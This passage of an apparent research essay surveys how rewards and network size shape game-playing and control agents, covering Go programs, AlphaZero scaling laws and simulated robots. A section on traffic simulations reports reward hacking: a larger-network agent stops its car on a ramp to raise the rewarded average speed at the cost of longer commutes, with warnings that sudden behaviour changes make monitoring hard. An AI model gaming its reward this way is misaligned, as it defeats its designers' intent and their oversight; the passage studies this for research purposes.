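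The argument depends only on the points reward always being higher for a larger margin. A designer could shrink or inflate the value of large margins without changing which moves have the highest and lowest values, so all such rewards share the same optimal play. Differences between them can affect only players who play less than optimally.

### How averaging separates the two rewards

No program can compute M on a full board, so programs rely on estimates. Most strong ones follow the design of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017. A neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. A tree search then explores hundreds or thousands of continuations, looking more often at promising ones, and averages the network's estimates over the positions it reaches after each move. The program improves through self-play, playing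 games against copies of itself. After each batch of games, the network learns to predict the moves that the search chose and how the games ended.

Suppose White's search has found a safe move and a gamble. After the safe move, White wins by 0.5 points in 90 percent of the continuations and loses by 1.5 in the rest. After the gamble, White wins by 40.5 in 20 percent and loses by 5.5 in the rest. With the win reward, the safe move scores 0.9 and the gamble scores 0.2, so White plays the safe move. With the points reward, the safe move averages 0.3 points and the gamble averages 3.7, so White gambles and usually loses.

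The first paper on the SAI program, *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), gives this as the reason for not simply swapping one reward for the other. A perfect player would not face this conflict. Go involves no chance, so each of White's moves either wins or loses against best play, and the percentages reflect only the uncertainty left by the search and the network. The conflict is therefore an example of effect (c), in which a setting changes what a limited player does.

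The minimax argument also assumes that the opponent always makes the best reply. Against an opponent who often blunders, a player rewarded for points might accept a small risk of losing for a large average gain in points, even with unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of how likely each blunder was.

By contrast, a player who is behind can lose more points by playing to win. Wu, who wrote KataGo and posts on Go forums as lightvector, describes such a case in the thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*. A program could accept a stable endgame and lose by about 4 points. Instead, it starts a complicated fight because it occasionally wins that way, even though it loses by 20 points on average.

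### Points lost in won games

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, often won by a very small margin after giving up points near the end. The professional player Michael Redmond, commenting on games that AlphaGo played against itself, often found the winner's lead shrinking from 1.5 or 2.5 points to 0.5 over about the last 20 moves. These moves didn't make the win any safer, but AlphaGo received the same reward for a win by any margin.

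Morandin and colleagues had a strong 9×9 version of Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, play 200 games against a weaker network. SAI did the same with a setting that favours large margins. Two strong amateurs then examined 20 games won by each program, without knowing which program had played which game. They found no point-losing moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's games, compared with 11 of Leela Zero's. SAI won by 16.0 points on average and Leela Zero by 6.3.

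Leela Zero was nevertheless the stronger program, winning 359 of the 400 games the two played. The assessors were weaker players than the programs, so they may have missed subtle mistakes or misjudged some good moves. But the counts fit the minimax argument, since a player rewarded only for winning can be very strong and still waste points it doesn't need.

### Leela Zero Score

Many Go programmers believed that training on points didn't work, but there was little published evidence. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) sought evidence in *Leela Zero Score*. They applied Leela Zero's method to a 9×9 board and replaced the result of each game with its margin, divided by 81. The search averaged expected margins instead of chances of winning. They also removed the rules that end a game early once the winner is clear, because a program playing for points can still improve its score.

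Each training cycle began with 2,000 self-play games. The newly trained network then played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it if it won at least 55 percent. When progress stalled, Pasqualini and colleagues enlarged the network, in four steps, from 2 layers with 64 filters each to 12 layers with 256. They had decided in advance to stop after 40 cycles without a new best network, and reached that point after 1.4 million games.

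The best network lost 14 of its 15 games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, though it had been clearly ahead in several of them. Its style was direct and aggressive. It would not sacrifice a few stones for a better result elsewhere, and it failed to foresee Metta's sacrifices. In several balanced positions it tried to extend its lead instead of settling for a narrow win, and lost as a result. White's gamble in the example above is the same kind of mistake, and Pasqualini and colleagues suggest that the reward may have caused it.

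The network also played four SAI networks, which had learned only from wins and losses. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

| Approximate rating of the SAI network | Share of games won by Leela Zero Score |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.985 |
| 2500 | 0.925 |
| 3000 | 0.480 |
| 3500 | 0.155 |

So Leela Zero Score was about as strong as the third of these networks. SAI's training run, which used a similar number of games, ended about 1,500 rating points higher. Pasqualini and colleagues calculate from this gap that Leela Zero Score would beat the strongest SAI less than once in 5,000 games. That figure is an extrapolation and probably too exact. By the same formula, a player level with the third network should win about 5 percent of its games against the fourth, but Leela Zero Score won 15.5 percent. Against another network rated 3500, it lost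 every game. A single rating describes these results poorly, but SAI was clearly the stronger program.

It is less clear whether the reward caused the gap. Pasqualini and colleagues write that the two programs used the same training method, but the descriptions of the two differ in several ways. SAI received extra information about the position, such as which moves were illegal. It trained at many values of komi, while Leela Zero Score always used 7.5. A third of SAI's training games started from the middle of other games. Each new SAI network replaced the old one without having to beat it.

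That last difference could be important, because the test for new networks in Leela Zero Score counted wins. A network that had learned to score more points on average but won slightly fewer games would have failed it. This mismatch between training for points and testing for wins may be part of the reason progress stopped. It is less likely that the network was too small, since the last enlargement, at about 900,000 games, brought no real improvement.

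Pasqualini and colleagues ran this training only once, on one small board. The paper later appeared as *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games*, with the same finding that the network trained on points stopped improving too early. The experiment can't show whether this happened because the reward led to bad choices or because it made the network hard to train.

### SAI's imaginary handicaps

SAI offers a way to separate those two explanations, because it can play for larger margins without any retraining. Its network doesn't output a single chance of winning. It outputs two numbers, α (alpha) and β (beta), which give the chance of winning for any number x of bonus points:

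P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + x)))

Here α is the lead on the board that the network predicts for the player to move, and x is the komi, positive for White and negative for Black. β measures how sharply one point changes the chance of winning, so it is high near the end of a game, when few points remain in doubt. SAI still learns only from wins and losses, but it can learn both α and β because it trains on similar positions at different values of komi, including many where the komi makes the position even.

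Suppose β is 2 and White, with komi included, can choose between a move that leaves a lead of 6.5 points and one that leaves 4.5. The chances of winning are 0.999998 and 0.9999, too close for an approximate search to tell apart. If White had to give away 5.5 points, the leads would become 1 and −1, the chances would become 0.88 and 0.12, and the better move would be clear. The longer 2019 version of *SAI* explains that the chance of winning is a poor guide to the quality of a move when that chance is close to 0 or 1, so SAI can shift the comparison to a range where it is more informative.

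SAI averages the chance of winning over a range of imaginary handicaps. The range can run from no handicap to the one that would make the position exactly even. Morandin and colleagues tried several ranges with three strong networks, playing 400 games at a time and using the handicaps only when SAI's estimated chance of winning was above 50 percent. The table gives the results with White. "Halfway" is the handicap that brings the chance of winning halfway to 50 percent, and the margins are averages over the games SAI won.

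| Imaginary handicap | Wins against the same network | Margin | Wins against a weaker network | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| None to halfway | 64.2% | 17.5 | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| None to even | 60.8% | 18.7 | 95.5% | 24.2 |
| Halfway to even | 52.5% | 22.4 | 90.7% | 36.2 |

The networks' weights are the same in every row of a column, so the win rates fall because of what the search maximises, not because of unstable training. This is better evidence of a real conflict between winning and scoring than Leela Zero Score provides, although SAI still averages chances of winning here, not raw margins. The drop in win rate also depends on the opponent. Against an equal, White's win rate fell by 17 percentage points at the setting that produced the largest margins, but against the weaker network, the mildest setting more than doubled the margin without measurably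 lowering the win rate.

When SAI is far behind, it can add imaginary bonus points to its score. Morandin and colleagues tried this in games where the weaker network started with two extra stones, partly offset by a higher komi. The bonus raised the win rates of two of the three strong networks from under 5 percent to 12.0 and 22.5 percent, but it did not noticeably help the third.

### KataGo's mixed reward

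KataGo adds a small reward for points to a large one for winning. Wu wanted the program to be useful for analysing people's games and for playing with a handicap, where pure win-seekers do badly. For a final margin of x points, KataGo's search maximises the average of

u(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second term, b is the width of the board, x₀ is the margin the network predicts at the start of the search, and c sets the weight on points. In KataGo's main training run, c was 0.5 for the first two days and 0.4 after that.

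The arctangent is steep near x₀ and flattens out further away. On a 19×19 board with c at 0.4, one point more than expected adds about 0.013, as much as raising the chance of winning by 0.7 percentage points. Forty extra points add only 0.29, and no margin can add more than 0.4. If White faces the earlier choice on such a board, with x₀ at 0, the safe move is worth about 0.80 and the gamble −0.60. KataGo therefore picks up low-risk points when it is already winning, but gains little by risking the game for a huge margin.

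KataGo's reward u(x) always rises with the margin, so perfect play for the reward is the same as perfect play for points. The arctangent affects only imperfect players, by changing how they weigh uncertain results.

KataGo also uses points without making them its goal. During training, its network has to predict the final margin and the owner of every intersection on the board, as well as the winner. Wu compared shorter runs with and without these extra predictions and found that they made learning noticeably more efficient. He argues that the network can't tell from a loss alone which area of the board it misjudged, but can from a map of who owned each intersection. Information about points can therefore help a program learn even if maximising them would not. This suggests that Leela Zero Score's trouble came more from averaging margins during the search than from learning to predict them,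 though the two programs differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### A scoring rule that changes the best strategy

Ancient Chinese scoring had a "group tax". A connected group of stones needs two empty points inside it, called eyes, to be safe from capture. Under the tax these two points don't count, so a player loses 2 points for each safe group. Suppose Black leads by 3.5 points under modern scoring but has four safe groups to White's two. Under the tax Black loses 8 points and White loses 4, so White wins by 0.5.

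The tax causes effect (a), because a perfect player would have to play differently under it, whether rewarded for winning or for points. Changing komi has a milder effect. It adds the same amount to every possible result, so the points-optimal moves stay the same, though won positions can become lost ones.

Wu trained KataGo under varying rules, so people can watch the same program play under both systems. He posted three games with the tax in lightvector, *Some more group tax games! ("ancient" rules)*. In these games, KataGo played for territory much less than people expect of modern programs and emphasised the centre more, where it is easier to keep stones connected in a few large groups. In the same thread, John Fairbairn, who writes about the history of Go, said the old Chinese masters had also moved into the centre early. They mostly moved one space at a time, while KataGo often took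 longer leaps.

Three selected games are weak evidence about style. But the shift is in the direction one would expect from the rule, and human masters who had learned the game quite differently from KataGo shifted the same way. A change in what good play requires explains this more easily than a quirk of KataGo's training does.

### KataGo against an exact solver

Some Go endgames are simple enough to solve, so researchers can compare KataGo with perfect play. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used positions in which safe stones divide the board into small separate areas. An exact solver can find perfect play in endgames of more than 60 moves by analysing each area separately and combining the results.

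The hardest test was a set of 22 puzzles from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each puzzle, White moves first and can win by exactly half a point, but usually only one or two moves achieve this. A strong KataGo network without search found a winning move 58 percent of the time. Searching 100 positions raised this to 74 percent.

Searching more positions, up to 102,400, improved the results at first and then made them worse. In one puzzle, KataGo estimated every move's chance of winning at below 0.4, although one move wins, and its longest searches looked almost entirely at a losing move. In another, a short search found a winning move, but a longer search switched to a losing move. KataGo's estimates in that puzzle were high for both winning and losing moves, so they did little to help a longer search tell the two apart.

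KataGo did better on 126 easier positions, which Husna and Müller took from games that the solver had played perfectly. Searching 100 positions, it found a winning move in 98.3 percent of these endgames. When it played such endgames out against the solver, using a larger search, it kept the win in 90.8 percent of matches. A match takes many moves, and a single mistake can lose it when the margin is half a point.

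Such puzzles are unusual because their designers made the result depend on tiny differences in value. But KataGo has weaknesses outside these puzzles too. Husna and Müller cite work by Wang and colleagues, who trained programs to exploit KataGo. Those programs won more than 97 percent of their games against it, even when it used some search.

The solver also shows how KataGo chooses among winning moves. In some positions, one move is best in a stricter sense because it gains at least as much in its own area as any other move would gain elsewhere. In one set of 345 such positions, KataGo found a winning move every time when it searched 100 positions, but it found the strictly best move only 73.8 percent of the time. Husna and Müller suggest that it focuses on finding any win and not on small differences between moves. That would fit a reward dominated by winning. The other winning moves aren't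 necessarily mistakes, though, because a smaller local gain doesn't always lead to a worse final score.

A smaller board would allow a more direct test of the minimax argument. Morandin and colleagues believe that SAI's best networks played perfectly or very nearly so on 7×7, searching only 250 positions per move. If rewarding points hurts only imperfect players, a program trained for points on that board should eventually win as often as SAI. If it still played worse after long training, that would probably be because points are harder to learn from, even where perfect play is achievable.

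## Board-game networks of different sizes

Changing the size of a Go program's neural network can affect how close the program gets to optimal play, which is effect (c) from the first section. Unlike rewarding the program for points instead of wins, changing the network's size doesn't alter what the search aims for. Larger networks get closer to optimal play in Connect Four, Pentago and Hex, but researchers found that in Oware and checkers, programs became weaker once their networks passed a certain size.

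### How AlphaZero learns

Most of the evidence comes from AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that also combines a network with tree search and self-play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes it in detail. The network gives each move a probability p and each position a value v, from −1 for an expected loss to 1 for an expected win. Its weights start at random, so both outputs are useless at first.

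Each step of the tree search starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it hasn't evaluated yet. There it takes the network's value, or the actual result if the game is over. At every position on the way down, it picks the move with the highest

Q + c × p × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves with a high probability p but few visits, and it shrinks as the visits increase.

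Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.3, and c is 2. After eight steps, the search has tried A seven times, with an average value of 0.2, and B once, with a value of 0.1. A now scores 0.2 + 0.49 = 0.69 and B scores 0.1 + 0.85 = 0.95, so the next step tries B. If B leads to good positions, the search keeps returning to it, and after 300 steps it may have visited B 240 times and A 60 times. The visit shares, 0.8 and 0.2, are usually a better guide than the network's original probabilities because they reflect what happens several moves later.

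The program plays both sides of a game, choosing its moves according to these shares. When the game ends with result z, each position in it becomes a training example. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where π is a move's share of the visits and Σ adds up over the moves. (Silver and colleagues also include a small penalty on large weights.) The first term pulls the value towards the actual result. The second pulls the probabilities towards the search's shares, so the probability of B rises from 0.3 towards 0.8. The next search then starts from better probabilities and produces better games to learn from. With this loop and no human games, AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

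### Strength rises with size

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago. In Pentago, players place marbles on a 6×6 board, rotate one of its quarters after each placement, and try to line up five. The networks were fully connected, meaning each neuron received input from every neuron in the previous layer, and their layers ranged from 4 to 256 neurons wide. Neumann and Gros trained six agents of each size and gave each one 300 search steps per move.

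They measured strength with a number S for each player, chosen so that player 1 should score S₁/(S₁ + S₂) on average against player 2, with a draw counting as half a win. (An Elo rating is 400 times the logarithm of S to base 10.) Strength rose as a power of the number of weights N:

S ∝ N^0.88 in Connect Four, and S ∝ N^0.87 in Pentago

A network with twice as many weights as its opponent should therefore score about 65 percent, and one with ten times as many about 88 percent. Playing strength stopped rising with network size only near perfect play. In Connect Four, the largest agents came within 10 Elo points of a program that plays perfectly, so the differences between agents shrank near that level, as predicted in the first section.

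Results in Hex are similar. Players take turns filling cells on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero networks, from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones also varied the length of training, so the resulting law relates strength to total training computation, not to network size alone. Each tenfold increase in computation added about 500 Elo points until play was nearly perfect. An agent with twice its opponent's training computation won roughly two thirds of the time. Strength rose smoothly, with no sudden jump that might indicate a key insight, and the best agents on the 9×9 board were on a par with a program that plays perfectly at that size.

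Larger networks and deeper searches can partly replace each other. On the 9×9 board, Jones found that ten times more training computation made up for searching about fifteen times less. But larger networks are slower to evaluate. When Neumann and Gros gave all their Connect Four agents the same computation per move, strength rose with network size only up to a point, because the largest networks could run very few search steps. In *PureTD*, Strehl (2026) explains that designers of backgammon programs also choose between a larger network and more search. Strehl's network plays without search, yet it is stronger than GNU Backgammon's smaller networks searching one move ahead, and at least 3.5 times faster.

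### Networks fit frequent positions first

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) examined how accurately networks of different sizes judged individual positions, because a rating doesn't show what a network has learned. They added Oware and checkers to the two earlier games and used fully connected networks with three hidden layers of varying width, again with 300 search steps per move.

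They first ranked the positions in the agents' games from most to least common. The frequency of the position at rank n was roughly proportional to 1/nᵃ, with an exponent a of about 0.8 to 1.0. Word frequencies follow the same pattern, which linguists call Zipf's law. With an exponent of 1, the 100th most common position appears a tenth as often as the 10th.

The pattern comes mainly from the way games branch. If a game has seven options on every turn, players move at random, and no two routes lead to the same position, then each of the 7 positions after the first move appears in one game in 7, each of the 49 after the second in one in 49, and each of the 343 after the third in one in 343. When positions are ranked by frequency, the last in each group rank 7th, 56th and 399th, so frequency is roughly inversely proportional to rank, though it falls in steps. Real rules and non-random play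 smooth out the steps. Human chess and Go openings follow a similar law, but human taste is probably not the reason, since AlphaZero never sees human games.

Neumann and Gros then compared the networks' values (v) in Connect Four with the true results (z) from a solver. The error (z − v)² was smaller for larger networks. It was lowest on the most common positions and tended to rise as positions became rarer. This is surprising because the most common positions are the hardest to calculate. They are mostly openings, with nearly the whole game still to come, and the time the solver needed to evaluate a position fell steeply as positions became rarer.

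This order fits a theory that Michaud and colleagues proposed for language models in 2023. They proposed that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge, each taking up a fixed amount of its capacity. It learns the most frequently useful pieces first, and a larger network also learns less frequently useful ones. The theory doesn't fit AlphaZero exactly. It predicts a sharp jump in error where a network's capacity runs out, but Neumann and Gros found a gradual rise. Its formula for how errors shrink with size also only works if the frequency exponent is above 1, which isn't the case for board positions. Finally, what a network learns about one position often applies to others, so positions are not separate pieces of knowledge.

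There is some direct evidence that frequency matters. AlphaZero can choose moves in proportion to their search visits raised to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called the temperature. If two moves have 240 and 60 visits, lowering T from 1 to 0.25 raises the chance of choosing the first from 80 to 99.6 percent. Games repeat more at low temperatures, which changes how often positions occur. When Neumann and Gros varied T within a range that didn't affect the quality of individual moves, the exponent linking strength to network size changed along with the frequency exponent. They also cite a chess experiment by Ruoss and colleagues, in which a network solved puzzles better when all positions appeared equally often in its training data than when common ones appeared more often.

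The frequency of positions is thus a source of inductive bias in self-play. A network too small to fit every position will fit the common ones, even if its evaluations would be more useful in others. In Connect Four, the common positions are also the ones where its evaluations are most useful.

### Oware and checkers

Oware players take turns picking up all the seeds from one of their six houses and sowing them one by one around a board of twelve. The game starts with 48 seeds, and a player who captures 25 wins. Captures remove seeds from the board, so fewer arrangements remain possible. Three seeds, for example, can be distributed among twelve houses in only 364 ways. Captures also empty the board in checkers, where two opposing kings can stand on the 32 playable squares in just 992 ways. But in Connect Four and Pentago the board fills up, so games can end in a vast number of positions.

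Many games of Oware and checkers pass through the same few endings, so some endings are among the most common positions. In Oware, the hundred most common positions are all openings, but from about rank 164 onwards, more than 80 percent are endings.

In both games, strength rose steadily with network size and then fell. Neumann and Gros examined the Oware networks' errors to find out why. In all but the largest networks, the error jumped by up to a factor of ten at the rank where endings began to predominate. The largest networks had no such jump and predicted endings much better, but they predicted openings worse than the small networks did. During training, the largest network first improved on openings and then got worse. It kept improving on endings, so its average error fell, and a designer who watched only that average would have missed the decline on openings.

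A network's knowledge of endings adds little to a program that can search them. Suppose four moves remain in a game and each offers up to three choices. At most 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 positions remain, so a search of 300 steps can reach the final results without relying on the network. In an Oware opening, a player may have six choices per move. Searching every continuation three moves deep takes 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 steps, and the end of the game is still far off. The program's choice there depends heavily on the network's values, much as the short-sighted forager in the corridor depended on its shaping reward.

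### Why a large network might forget its openings

Neumann and Gros suggest that the network's training targets are stable for endings but not for openings. The target for an opening is the game's result z, which depends on how well both sides play the rest of the game. Weak players may usually draw from a position that strong players usually win, so the correct value changes as the program improves. Near the end, one side is often so far ahead that skill makes no difference to the result. Neumann and Gros also cite Sokar and colleagues, who found in 2023 that changing the targets during training can leave some neurons permanently inactive, which reduces the network's capacity.

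For example, suppose there are 150 common openings. A small network has room for only those 150 positions, while a large one has room for 10,000, nearly all of them endings. If the results of the openings then change, the small network's predictions are all wrong, and training pushes it to relearn them. Only 1.5 percent of the large network's predictions are wrong, and correcting them may make it less accurate on some endings. It could therefore settle into a state where its overall error is low but its predictions for openings are poor.

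This argument counts every position equally, but training gives more weight to positions that appear more often. If frequencies followed Zipf's law with an exponent of exactly 1, the 150 most common positions would account for 57 percent of all appearances of the top 10,000, so errors on them would still have a large effect on training. The large network could still get stuck, but the low share of openings among its positions doesn't show that it would.

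The most direct test of the explanation also failed. Removing late positions from the training data should have solved the problem if an excess of endings were the only cause, but it didn't. Neumann and Gros suggest that the material large networks concentrate on may overlap only partly with late positions. Their analysis also leaves out positions that appeared only once in training, which are most of the distinct positions. In checkers, endings become common more gradually, so they could not find a clear transition like the one in Oware. Their 2022 paper also found that a network's error on solved positions predicted its strength poorly, so the errors on openings may not account for the whole decline.

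The decline also depends on how the networks are trained. Another group of Oware agents, trained with different settings, reached higher ratings, which shows that the first group had not reached perfect play. In an earlier paper, *Size Scaling in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Neumann and Gros, 2022), strength in Oware rose with network size over the whole range tested, but the paper warned that this trend would eventually break if designers enlarged the network without adjusting the settings that control learning. Another kind of network might also behave differently. According to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026), convolutional networks, which detect the same local patterns across the board, usually generalise better in board games than fully connected ones.

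The Oware results are good evidence that size can change which parts of a game a network learns well, but much weaker evidence about why. They also complicate the prediction that differences of type (c) shrink as agents become more powerful. A larger network can represent everything a smaller one can, but with a fixed training method it may end up further from optimal play. Someone who extrapolated from the small Oware networks would have predicted the wrong direction for the larger ones.

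### What the search finds before the network does

In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square and removing it along with every square below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left corner loses. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared AlphaZero's moves with a solver's. On a 10×11 board, AlphaZero found a winning move only 47 percent of the time when one existed. It became consistently correct only late in the game, when few squares were left, as one would expect if the search was making up for a network that had not learned the general pattern.

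Kong and colleagues then added the solver's best moves to the training data for some positions, without changing the search. On the same board, the agent now played every winning position correctly in all 60 test games, and it played correctly in 29 of 35 positions that came from random play. The network therefore had enough capacity to play much better than self-play had taught it to. Differences in what networks learn can come from their training data as well as their size.

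In Connect Four, AlphaZero matched the solver on 78.5 percent of moves. Some of the mismatches may not be real mistakes, because the solver ranks faster wins higher while AlphaZero's reward is the same for any win. But the agents also gave away won positions, often from the first few moves. Neumann and Gros's largest agents were nearly perfect by their ratings, so the two teams' networks evidently differed in strength even though they used the same basic method.

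Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) examined the internals of the Hex networks that Jones had trained in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*. They studied nine patterns that human players learn. One is the bridge, in which two stones have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other, so the stones are effectively connected. Lovering and colleagues called a pattern short-term if using it would complete a winning chain, and long-term if it would only be useful later.

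Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each pattern, some with the pattern and some without. For each layer of the network, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the neurons' activity whether the pattern was present. To check that the classifier was detecting knowledge of Hex, they subtracted its accuracy on boards with scrambled cells. Long-term patterns were easiest to detect in the middle layers and short-term patterns in the final ones. This may be because short-term patterns directly affect the next move, or because recognising them requires information from the whole board and therefore more layers. They did not test either explanation.

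The main network had eight layers of 512 neurons, but networks with two and four layers arranged the two kinds of knowledge in much the same way. A network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, one with four layers of 512 and the main network each won 92.2 percent of their games as Black against a program that plays perfectly. Black can always win at Hex, so a perfect player would have won them all. Nothing in these tests suggests that larger Hex networks lose their long-term knowledge as the Oware networks lost their openings.

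Lovering and colleagues also set up boards on which the program had to use a pattern to win. During training, the program began to pass these tests before the classifiers could detect the patterns in its network. Apparently the search found the right moves first, and the network learned them later by imitating the search. By the end of training, the program used all the connecting patterns successfully. It was worse at avoiding cells that can't affect the result, filling them in about a quarter of the tests. Like the Go programs rewarded only for winning, it lost nothing by wasting moves in a game it was going to win.

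### A weakness that a different network did not remove

A network's type, like its size, can bias what it learns. Silver and colleagues point out that convolutional networks suit Go, where the same local rules apply everywhere on the board, better than chess, where a queen can cross the board in one move. The bias could also cause mistakes in Go. Strong Go programs badly misjudge a certain kind of position, which Wang and colleagues' programs exploited to beat KataGo. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method of judging whether stones are safe, which fails for larger groups.

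Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go program with a transformer, a type of network that can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. With enough search, it played at the level of top professionals, but it had the same blind spot, so the convolutional design was not the cause, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same gaps in its knowledge, and that opponent may rarely exploit a mistake that both sides make. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another type of network would solve the problem.

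## Simulated traffic and robots: new strategies at larger sizes

In the board games, a larger network mostly changed how well a program played. In some control tasks, where an agent steers cars or moves a robot's joints, larger networks learned visibly different behavior. With a larger network, a car stopped on the ramp instead of joining the highway, and a humanoid walked instead of throwing itself at its goal. The humanoid's designers wanted it to walk, but the car stopped because the traffic designers had unintentionally rewarded the wrong behavior.

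### The car that stopped merging

In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt published *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, a study of how agents of different abilities behave when trained on flawed rewards. They used an Atari game and simulations of road traffic, a government's response to a pandemic, and blood-sugar control. For each environment, they wrote a designer's reward and one or more plausible but flawed internal rewards, for a total of nine flawed rewards. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and scored them on both kinds. They varied capacity by changing the width and depth of the networks. The largest networks had a hundred to ten thousand times as many weights as the smallest, depending on the environment.

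In the merging example, the agent controls the acceleration of a car on a ramp, and a model of human driving controls the other cars. The designer wants short commutes, but the internal reward is for a high average speed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a version of this simulator in which both rewards also include terms for acceleration and for the gaps between cars. Speed (or commute time) and acceleration each have a weight of 1, and the gaps have a weight of 0.1.

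An agent with a small network let its car merge onto the highway, but one with a large network stopped the car on the ramp, because merging slows the larger number of cars on the highway.

Suppose nine cars are on the highway, one is on the ramp, and each has 1 kilometre to go. If the car on the ramp merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second and arrive after 50 seconds. If it stops, the other nine travel at 25 metres per second and arrive after 40 seconds, but it is still on the ramp when the simulation ends, say after 300 seconds. Stopping raises the internal reward, because the average speed rises from 20 to (9 × 25 + 0)/10 = 22.5 metres per second, but it lowers the designer's reward, because the average commute rises from 50 to at least (9 × 40 + 300)/10 = 66 seconds.

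If we ignore the smaller terms, stopping one of n cars raises the average speed whenever the others speed up by a factor of more than n/(n − 1). With ten cars, it is enough for the other nine to go from 20 to 22.3 metres per second. A stopped car can't lower the average speed by more than its own share, but its commute gets longer the longer it waits.

Rewarding speed instead of commute time changes which policy is optimal, which is effect (a) from the first section. The difference between the small and the large network is effect (c). Both agents had the same internal reward, but the one with the small network fell short of that reward's optimum in a way that happened to suit the designer. According to a calculation, the recency reward that helped the short-sighted foragers would have misled a much stronger planner. In the traffic simulator, the internal reward did mislead stronger agents.

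Pan and colleagues varied training time, action precision and observation noise as well as network size. As agents became more capable, the designer's return fell with five of the nine flawed rewards. In four of those five cases, it fell sharply when the agent's behaviour changed in kind. They called these sudden changes phase transitions and warned that they make monitoring difficult, since a designer who tests only agents below the threshold will see nothing wrong.

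### Later work on the same simulators

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reused the traffic, pandemic and blood-sugar simulators. It showed that higher speeds go with shorter commutes when the controlled cars drive roughly as people do, which is why a designer might choose to reward average speed. Training agents to maximise speed broke that correlation and made commutes longer than under the human-like policy.

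To remedy this, they subtracted a penalty when the agent entered situations that the human-like policy rarely reaches, such as standing still on an open ramp. They proved that the internal reward minus a suitable penalty gives a lower limit on how much the designer's return improves. The stronger the original correlation, the smaller the penalty can be. In every environment they tried, agents with the penalty scored higher on the designer's reward than the human-like policy. The penalty acts as an inductive bias towards behaviour for which the flawed reward matched the designer's reward well.

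These experiments confirm that agents exploit the flawed rewards, but they are weaker evidence about network size because they mainly compare training with and without the penalty. Greater ability also doesn't always lead to more exploitation. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger code-writing language models tended to exploit flawed tests less.

### Reaching goals with very deep networks

Networks for controlling simulated robots usually have two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested networks with up to 1,024. The robots were an arm, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. In each episode the agent receives a goal, such as a place to reach, and its score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that it spends near that goal. It gets no bonus for progress and no demonstrations.

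The agent learns by a method called contrastive reinforcement learning. One network turns a state and an action into a list of 64 numbers, and another turns a goal into a list of the same length. Training moves two lists closer together if the agent later reached that goal on the same run. It moves them apart if the goal comes from some other run. If d is the distance to the goal the agent really reached, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the distances to all the goals in the comparison, including that one, training increases

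e^(−d) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂) + …)

With four goals, the fraction is 0.25 if all the distances are equal, and about 0.71 if the true goal is at distance 1 and the other three are at distance 3. The distance thus comes to measure how likely an action is to lead to a goal soon. A third network, the policy, learns to choose actions that make this distance short.

Wang and colleagues compared networks with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 layers on ten tasks. Very deep networks are hard to train, so the researchers used shortcuts that add each four-layer block's input to its output. Each block then only has to learn a correction to its input. The table gives the average number of steps spent near the goal.

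| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, placing objects in a bin | 38 | 219 | 5.7 |
| Arm, pushing (easy) | 308 | 762 | 2.5 |
| Arm, pushing (hard) | 171 | 410 | 2.4 |
| Ant, U4 maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25 |
| Ant, U5 maze | 0.97 | 61 | 63 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 | 52 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 |
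| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051 |

The largest ratios come from tasks where the shallow network almost never succeeded. In the humanoid's big maze, the agent improves a thousandfold but is still near its goal only 6 percent of the time.

Depth also mattered more than the number of weights. Wang and colleagues compared networks with 8 layers of 256 neurons to networks with 4 layers of 2,048 neurons on three tasks. The deeper networks did better on all three, although the wider ones have many times more weights. So the number of weights alone doesn't measure capacity here, and two networks with the same number may learn quite different things.

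### Falling, walking and climbing

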